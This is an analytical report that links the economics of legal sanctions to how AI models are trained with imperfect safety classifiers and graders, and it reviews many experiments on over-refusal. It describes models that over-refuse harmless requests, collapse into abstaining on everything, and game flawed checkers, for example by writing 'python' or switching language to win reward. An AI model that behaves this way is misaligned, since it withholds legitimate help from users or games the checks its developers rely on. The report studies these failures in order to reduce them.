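The same effect can arise in tests of knowledge. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing always pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If c is the chance that the model's answer is correct, answering pays only if

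c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to c > t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

This assumes a perfect grader. Suppose the grader marks a share e of correct answers wrong. The chance of earning the point falls from c to c(1 − e), so answering now pays only if

c > t/(1 − e)

With a threshold of 90% and an error rate of 8%, the model needs to be more than 97.8% confident for answering to score better on average than "I don't know." At an error rate of 10%, even a model that is certain of its answer can only match the average score of "I don't know."

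| Stated threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed if the grader rejects 8% of correct answers | Rejection rate at which answering never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 54.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 87.0% | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 97.8% | 10% |
| 99% | 99 | Answering never pays | 1% |

Real graders make errors of this size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers. Checkers that follow fixed rules rejected, on average, 7% to 14% of correct answers to math problems and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. The paper calls these rejections false negatives because it counts an accepted answer as a positive result, but in this report's terms they are false positives.

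Many of these errors follow a pattern. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key lists "1/2." The model can then learn to write in the form the checker accepts, just as a firm can spend money on precautions that impress a court. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Adapting this way restores the reward, but it helps users only if they wanted the new format.

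Kalai and colleagues proposed their rule for tests, but developers can also use it as a training reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. With penalties from 1 to 5, the model abstained on most hard puzzles and few easy ones, but with a penalty of 20 it abstained on every puzzle. These puzzles had known solutions, so false flags were not the cause. In a subject where a less reliable checker rejected only 5% of correct answers, a penalty of 20 would make the average reward for answering lower than for abstaining, even for a model that was always right.

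### Ways to reduce false refusals

The first row of the table is the example in which a penalty of 30 makes the model refuse benign requests. Each later row makes one change, and refusing scores 0 in every row.

| Change | Average score for a benign answer | Average score for a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the classifier flags 5% of benign answers and 90% of harmful ones) | −0.5 | −26 |
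| Penalty of 10 | 0.5 | −8 |
| More accurate classifier, which flags 2% of benign answers | 0.4 | −26 |
| Higher evidence threshold, which flags 1% of benign answers and 60% of harmful ones | 0.7 | −17 |
| Graded penalty, which costs falsely flagged answers a fifth of the maximum and flagged harmful ones nine-tenths | 0.7 | −23.3 |
| Bonus of 1.5 for every answer | 1.0 | −24.5 |
| Rewards corrected for both error rates | 1.0 | −29 |

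Any one of these changes makes benign answers score higher than refusals, while harmful answers still score far below zero. Reducing the penalty is the simplest change, and it also follows from the formula for the best sanction when the detector is fixed and benign acts are common.

One way to make flags more accurate is to check rejected answers again. Gupta and Joshi report on a system called TinyV, which consults a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. It raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and added 6% to the time per training step. TinyV can reverse mistaken rejections but not mistaken acceptances, and it may wrongly accept some answers itself. Greater accuracy in checking doesn't always help much. A checker that was far better than a standard one at judging answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

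Kaplow's argument for combining high sanctions with strong evidence works well in the table, because the penalty is large enough to deter harmful answers even when the classifier misses 40% of them. But whether a flag counts as a mistake can depend on the policy. Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial," which developers can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one public test, a mid-sized version scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode, on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken flags. On another test with more permissive labels, it scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode.

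A high threshold is dangerous if the classifier always misses the same kind of harmful answer, because training will reinforce answers of that kind. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python." The trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. The table assumes that the classifier catches 60% of harmful answers, but that rate would soon fall if the model could learn to write the kind it misses.

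Calfee and Craswell's remedy, a smaller jump in the penalty at the legal limit, also has a counterpart in training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) set the safety reward for an answer to a harmful prompt at 1 minus the classifier's harmfulness score, so an answer with a low score loses only a little reward. This helps most when false flags tend to have low scores, and very little when the classifier gives harmless answers high scores.

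The table's bonus of 1.5 for answering is Png's subsidy, equal to the expected loss from a mistaken penalty. Subtracting 1.5 from the score of every refusal would have the same effect, because training responds only to differences between scores.

The Qwen3Guard team penalized refusals in a second reward scheme. An unsafe response scores −10 or lower, a refusal scores −5 or lower, and any other response receives its helpfulness score. If an ordinary answer has a helpfulness score of 0, refusing can score better on average only if the classifier would flag more than half of such answers. The training prompts were all harmful, so the scheme encouraged safe replies other than refusals.

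*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives the model a reward of 1 for answering a sensitive prompt and 0 for refusing it, plus a smaller reward for safety. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tests penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on questions that have an answer. With no penalty, the model abstained far too often. The largest penalty produced the fewest needless refusals and the best accuracy on answerable questions, but the model was best at declining unanswerable questions when there was no penalty.

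*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. The reward runs from 1 when all the model's attempts fail to −1 when they all succeed. A faulty checker would distort this reward too. If the checker rejected every correct answer to an easy question, the question would look impossible and abstaining would earn the maximum reward.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

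If a developer knows how often the checker makes each mistake, they can choose rewards that are right on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, do this for responses that are either correct or incorrect. Let e be the chance that the checker rejects a correct response and g the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The observed reward, R, is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. The corrected reward is

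(R − g) / (1 − e − g)

If e is 20% and g is 10%, an accepted response earns about 1.29 and a rejected one loses about 0.14. Correct responses then earn 1 on average, and incorrect ones earn 0. The rewards for acceptance and rejection equal the payments in Chakraborty and McAfee's version of the motorcycle example divided by 100, because both come from inverting the same table of error rates.

A similar correction fixes the graded-answer example, where the intended confidence threshold is 90% and the grader rejects 8% of correct answers. If the developer raises the reward for an answer marked correct from 1 to about 1.87 and keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at 9, the confidence needed to answer returns to 90%.

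The option to refuse makes such corrections more important. When a response can only be right or wrong, random errors multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − e − g, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula for deterrence. Right answers still score better as long as this factor is positive. Rad and colleagues conclude that such errors slow learning without changing its final result. El Mansouri and colleagues find that the model also ends up less accurate, because training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a weaker reward signal does less to offset it. When the model can also refuse, however, refusing earns a fixed reward that the checker's mistakes don't affect, so those mistakes can push the average score for a good answer below the reward for refusing.

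El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a reward model's error rates by setting aside 20% of their examples, putting errors into half of the correct answers and counting the model's mistakes. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With the correction, a small Llama model trained on its scores got 59.2% of grade-school math problems right, up from 52.5%. The gains on programming tasks were at most 1.5 points.

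El Mansouri and colleagues also had to change how training scales the rewards. Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards cancels any correction that only stretches or shifts all the rewards, so they either drop that step or divide instead by an estimate of what the spread would be without errors.

A single error rate is not enough if the classifier does worse on some topics. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, the average false-flag rate of 5% calls for a bonus of 0.5 per answer. But answers that mention drugs, weapons or poisons would still score −2.6, and the model would keep refusing those requests. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each example. It calibrates these estimates with a small set of reliable judgments, then corrects the training so that the reward model doesn't learn the mistakes.

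Corrections can still fail when errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. A correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the key solved the problem.

### Where the comparison with law fails

A legislature can rarely subsidize everyone who might be wrongly punished, but a developer can add a bonus to any response's score at no cost. A developer can also choose the training prompts and exempt those it already knows to be harmless from the safety check, whereas a court can't exempt people from trial on the grounds that it already knows they are innocent. Kim and Kumar train on a mixture of harmful prompts and prompts they already know to be harmless, and they score answers to the harmless ones only for helpfulness. The safety classifier never judges these answers, so it can't flag them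 by mistake.

Penalties in training also do no direct harm, since nobody goes to prison or loses their savings. A false flag instead harms users who later receive a refusal. This fits Kaplow's assumption that mistaken fines matter only through the acts they discourage, though that assumption is harder to accept in law.

Becker's argument for rare, severe penalties carries over less well to AI training. Checking outputs takes computing time, so a developer might consider checking fewer and raising the penalty. But while a person might fear a penalty they had only heard about, training responds only to penalties that actually occur. If the chance of a flag is one in 1,000 and the software samples 500 answers of a certain kind, there is a 61% chance that it flags none of them, and the penalty then has no effect, however large it is.

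The size of a penalty can also cancel out when the software divides scores by their spread. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect. Suppose a group contains seven refusals, which score 0, and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the spread by the same proportion. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65. Once answers become rare, training therefore favors answering whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer wanted 90% confidence. The refusal condition compares average rewards, so it doesn't always predict which response this kind of training favors.

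The economic models assume that people compare expected sanctions. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, in which successful responses spread without foresight. So telling an AI model about a penalty may affect its behavior much less than training it with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

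Perhaps the most important difference is that refusals spread to questions that were never penalized. In the economic models, each person decides about their own act, and a fine for one activity doesn't make people give up another that carries no risk. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so penalizing its answers to one kind of question can change its answers to others.

Che and colleagues showed this by training a small model on a mix of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong. They penalized wrong answers and let the model abstain. Within ten training steps, the typical chance that it would answer an easy question fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer the easy questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only,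 and the model kept answering the easy ones.

Ordinary training may have less extreme effects, because the researchers designed the mixture so that answering everything would lose points on average, and the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word. Models can also recover. A larger model in the same study started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% and then fell back to about 10%.

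But recovery becomes difficult once the model refuses almost every time. If all the responses in a group are refusals, they get the same score, so training doesn't favor any of them. *KARL* (2026) describes this as an irreversible collapse that can follow too much abstention early in training. Motorcyclists who have given up riding can start again when they hear that inspections have improved, but a model that never answers in training never earns the reward for answering, even after the developer has fixed the classifier.

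Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it earns reward for correct answers and accurate confidence reports. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. This suits questions with checkable answers but is less suitable for harmful requests, which the developer doesn't want the model to practice answering.

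## AI evidence: training experiments and tests of released models

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if no classifier ever flags a harmless answer. For example, training that correctly teaches it to refuse someone who wants to poison a neighbor may also make it refuse people who ask which mushrooms are poisonous. Many companies also run a separate filter that blocks suspicious requests, whatever the model would have answered. These all look much like refusals to the user, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

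| Cause | What happens | Does it need a false positive in training? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | Training penalizes harmless answers by mistake | Yes | A smaller penalty, a better classifier or corrected rewards |
| Spillover | The model learns to refuse harmful requests and also refuses harmless ones that look similar | No | Training on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones |
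| Filters | A separate classifier blocks requests or answers when people use the model | No, but the filter makes false positives of its own | A better filter or a higher evidence threshold |

The refusal condition compares the average score of an answer with that of a refusal. It describes false flags, while the recent experiments mostly concern spillover.

### Tests built from requests that only look harmful

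Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest (2023) has 250 such prompts, written by hand and checked by experts. OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories, including a set of 1,319 that are hard even for strong models.

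These tests use prompts chosen because models tend to get them wrong, and most real requests look nothing like them. A model's score therefore doesn't measure the share of users' requests it refuses.

### How refusals spread to similar requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026) measured spillover by removing the harmful part of harmful requests and keeping the rest, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a question about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became one about how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally.

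Researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and refused only 3.6% of the triggers. They then trained it to imitate refusals of the original harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, giving the refusals a weight of 20%. Afterward the model refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of looser rewordings, which were less similar to the harmful requests.

The researchers also trained a model only on refusals. It refused every trigger and 96% of the looser rewordings, but this is weaker evidence because such a model may refuse almost anything.

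One remedy, making the harmless training examples resemble the harmful ones, was tested by comparing about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public dataset, with only 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. The comparison was run with both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the same version of Llama 3.

| Training | Ordinary requests refused | Math problems refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
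|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 17% | 85% |
| Imitation, ordinary examples | 57% | 96% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Imitation, matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 7% | 0% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 4% | 0% | 57% | 10% |

Training by imitation on ordinary examples produced a model that refused nearly all grade-school math problems. Reinforcement learning with the same examples did not affect math, and the resulting model wrongly refused mostly requests that looked harmful. It refused 98% of the hard OR-Bench prompts but only 7% of ordinary requests, which shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to everyday use.

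Matched examples helped under both methods but made the models somewhat less safe. On another set of harmful requests, the model trained by reinforcement learning answered 25% when trained on matched examples and 8% when trained on ordinary ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model refusing less of everything. Xue and colleagues also write that their method brought refusals below the level before safety training, but their figures for imitation training show refusals at or above that level on every test.

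The examples had to match the triggers closely. When the researchers built the examples from looser rewordings, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55–60%, though the model also answered fewer harmful requests.

### Teaching the model to tell requests apart

Lu and colleagues explain spillover by looking at how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another. The change is roughly proportional to a measure of how similar the model's parameters make the two prompts:

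ΔP(refusal of prompt x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

The similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high before safety training and stayed high throughout. Each time a model was trained to refuse a harmful prompt, it therefore also became more likely to refuse the lookalikes. Refusals of ordinary prompts also rose for a while. One small model's probability of refusing them reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

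To solve this, the researchers added a stage before safety training. Using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, they trained the model to represent the two groups differently in its middle layers. They then ran the usual safety training, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts refused, usual training | With the extra stage | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts, usual training | With the extra stage |
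|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 29% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 15% | 7% | 9% |

After the extra stage, the two larger models were slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless prompts. However, a judge model chose their answers over those of models with the usual training only about 46% of the time.

Adding the XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to safety training worked less well. It cut refusals from 66% to 47% in the larger Qwen model, made no difference in Llama and slightly increased refusals in the small Qwen model. The extra stage greatly improved the XSTest results, but they are a poor guide because the models had already been trained on those prompts.

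A simpler change is to reword the refusals in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on three kinds of response to harmful requests: a statement of refusal, the reasons for declining, and both together. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests than the others. This held for safety datasets of every size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

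Kim and Kumar used reinforcement learning to address the same problem through the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas, up to a limit, and rewarded the final answer for being safe. They hoped that practice in working through the worst interpretation of a request would also make the model better at recognizing innocent requests.

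Half of the training prompts were harmful and half harmless. About a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench.

When Kim and Kumar added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The problem spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved it.

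One score summarizes the results. It is the quadratic mean of two rates: how often the model withstood attempts to extract harmful answers, and how often it answered harmless prompts that looked harmful. The new method scored 0.930, and ordinary training that rewarded only the safety of the answer scored 0.892. If both models had withstood every attack, they would have refused about 15% and 23% of the harmless prompts, respectively. Those are upper limits, because a model that failed to withstand some attacks must have refused fewer harmless prompts to get the same score.

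The new model was also somewhat harder to manipulate. When the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.90 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.87 under ordinary training.

### How much over-refusal is due to spillover

None of these three experiments measures how much each cause contributes to over-refusal, but their designs limit the possible role of false flags. In the imitation experiments of Xue and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, no classifier scored the model's answers, so none could penalize a harmless answer. Unless some of the supposedly harmful training prompts were really harmless, the whole increase in refusals came from spillover, in which the model applied correct lessons too broadly. Spillover alone was enough to make one model refuse nearly every hard OR-Bench prompt.

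In Kim and Kumar's experiment, the safety classifier never scored answers to harmless prompts. It could still have given a poor score to a safe answer to a harmful prompt, so the design doesn't completely rule out false flags.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) derives a mathematical condition under which training on harmful prompts is enough to push a given harmless prompt toward refusal. The condition held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the over-refused prompts examined, across three models and five passes through the training data. The share did not steadily decline as training went on.

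The 70% to 84% range does not measure the share of over-refusal that spillover causes, because other causes may also contribute where the condition holds, and spillover may still contribute where it fails. According to the paper, the result does not show that training on harmful prompts is the only cause.

The results also come from small models and fairly simple training. A company may train on far more harmless examples, which should reduce spillover, and use more automatic scoring, which creates more opportunities for false flags. The mix of causes in a released model could therefore be quite different.

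### The experiment that is missing

The theory predicts that over-deterrence from false flags depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of a mistaken flag. None of these experiments tests this prediction, because none varies both factors.

Earlier work covers parts of the question. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers to logic puzzles, but their puzzles had known solutions. El Mansouri and colleagues studied a checker that made mistakes, but the responses it checked were either correct or incorrect, with no option to refuse. Xue and colleagues raised the weight on refusals from 20% to 100%, which resembles a heavier penalty for harmful answers. But the change also removed all the helpful examples, so it doesn't show the effect of the weight alone.

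A direct test would train copies of the same model with different penalties and rates of false flags. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth 1 and a refusal 0. The table shows the average deduction from such an answer.

| False-flag rate | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The theory predicts that only the model in the bottom right corner will learn to refuse harmless requests, because it is the only one whose average deduction exceeds 1. The two models with an average deduction of 0.5 should behave alike. If the one with rare, large penalties refused more often, severity would matter apart from the average deduction, as it does for people who dislike risk.

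The top row, which has no false flags, would be just as informative, because any refusals of harmless requests there must come from spillover. If those refusals became more common as the penalty rose from 5 to 25, a severe penalty would discourage useful answers even with a perfect detector. The experiment would need a training method that doesn't divide rewards by their spread, because that division can cancel the effect of a larger penalty.

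### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed the aim of its safety training. Its earlier models had learned to judge the user's intent and either answer in full or refuse. This works for openly malicious requests, but many questions about biology or computer security could come from a student, a professional or a criminal, and the wording doesn't reveal which.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training that judges the response instead of the user. A response that breaks the safety policy loses reward, and worse violations lose more. Otherwise, the reward depends on how helpful the response is. A model can therefore do well on a doubtful question by explaining the general principles and leaving out the details that would help someone cause harm.

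OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and reported that it made responses safer and considerably more helpful. It also reported that safety improved most on questions with both good and bad uses, and that the remaining failures were less serious. The comparisons included controlled experiments as well as released models, so GPT-5's greater general ability is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

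The method resembles Calfee and Craswell's remedy of a penalty that starts small and rises with the violation. It also gives the model a better option than refusing. But it doesn't remove the effect of false flags, because a model can still avoid them by being vague, so tests of the method must measure helpfulness as well as refusals.

### What released models refuse

Some of the broadest evidence on released models concerns opinions, not dangerous knowledge. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked 26 models social survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a person from one of these countries. Fully trained models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of those on subjects such as the importance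 of family.

The researchers tracked refusals through training in one family of open models, OLMo. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 9% of the sensitive questions after learning to imitate good answers, 19% after training on which of two answers people preferred, and 36% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose between the first and second stages and fell slightly after the third.

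The refusals also seem to have withheld useful answers. When models refused a sensitive question, the researchers compared the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible survey responses with the human survey results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The difference is small, but if models refused because they didn't know the answer, one would expect the refused questions to score lower.

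GPT-5 was an exception. It refused sensitive questions hardly more often than ordinary ones, and it answered the sensitive ones more accurately than the other models did. This fits OpenAI's account of safe completions, though it can't show that the new training was responsible.

### What filters block

Anthropic's Claude models make it possible to separate the effects of a filter from those of the model behind it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

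The June 2026 system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Fable 5's filters were a larger obstacle, and Anthropic reported at release that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests.

The 5% includes sessions in which the safeguards triggered correctly, so it is not a false-positive rate. But most triggers can still be mistakes when harmful use is rare. If the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and only 0.5% of sessions were harmful, at least seven in eight triggers would be mistakes.

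Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. It was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. In Kaplow's model, a more harmful act can justify a lower evidence threshold, which supports this kind of choice. The new safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Claude model.

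Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier is not meant to block it, which is narrower than the usual definition in the economics of enforcement. If the policy is to block a whole category of security work, a well-intentioned researcher whose request is blocked doesn't count. The developer's false-positive rate can therefore fall while many harmless people still can't get an answer. Giving approved organizations access to Mythos helps some of these people, much as a license might exempt a locksmith from a ban on carrying lock picks.

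Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the 5.1 release, cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. The two have identical weights, so neither false flags in training nor spillover can explain the gap. According to the post, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, which would make the interventions false positives even by Anthropic's definition.

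The gap probably understates how often the safeguards flagged a task, because they can pass a flagged task to a less capable model instead of blocking it, and that model will complete some of these tasks. Suppose Mythos would complete 90% of the flagged tasks and the substitute 60%. A gap of 5.1 points would then mean that the safeguards had flagged 17% of all tasks.

No change to the training penalty would recover those points. A filter acts on each request separately and doesn't deter the model, so its effect depends on its accuracy and evidence threshold.

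### Mistakes in counting refusals

Measurements of refusals also produce false positives. Zahraei and colleagues used a language model to decide which responses were refusals, then asked three people to check 500 of the responses it had labeled as refusals. The three agreed with one another almost perfectly, and by majority vote they found that 136 of the 500 (27.2%) contained a real answer.

Many of these responses began like refusals but went on to answer the question. Some included a disclaimer that the model had no survey data, then gave an estimate. Others declined to give a personal opinion, then gave the requested number as an illustration.

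The researchers then applied a set of rules to all 218,901 responses that the language model had labeled as refusals. The rules marked 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. Human checks of a sample suggest that the rules were fairly reliable. The checkers agreed with 89% of the marks and found few non-refusals that the rules had missed. If the rules made errors at the same rates in the full set, about 35% of the labeled refusals were actually answers.

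The rules marked 27.6% of the sample of 500, nine points below the rate in the full set. A simple random sample of that size would very rarely differ by that much, so the sample may not have been representative, and the rules may have been less accurate on responses that nobody checked.

Correcting the labels only slightly reduced the average gap between refusal rates for sensitive and benign questions, from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points across all 26 models. For FANAR, a small Arabic model that tends to give long, hedged responses, the gap shrank from 20.5 points to 1.9. Under the original labels, FANAR would have ranked among the worst models for over-refusal because of its style.

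Xue et al. and Lu et al. counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot." This method can count a helpful answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology, and it can miss a polite response that contains nothing useful. Xue et al. also used it for harmful requests, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Some of the attacks they counted as successful may therefore have produced harmless replies.

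A refusal detector's errors matter more when the detector is part of the training. Kim and Kumar discouraged refusals of harmless prompts with a reward based partly on a judge model that checked for signs of refusal. If such a judge misclassifies a careful answer as a refusal, it penalizes the model being trained for its caveats, and that model may learn to leave out warnings users need, such as which household cleaners not to mix.
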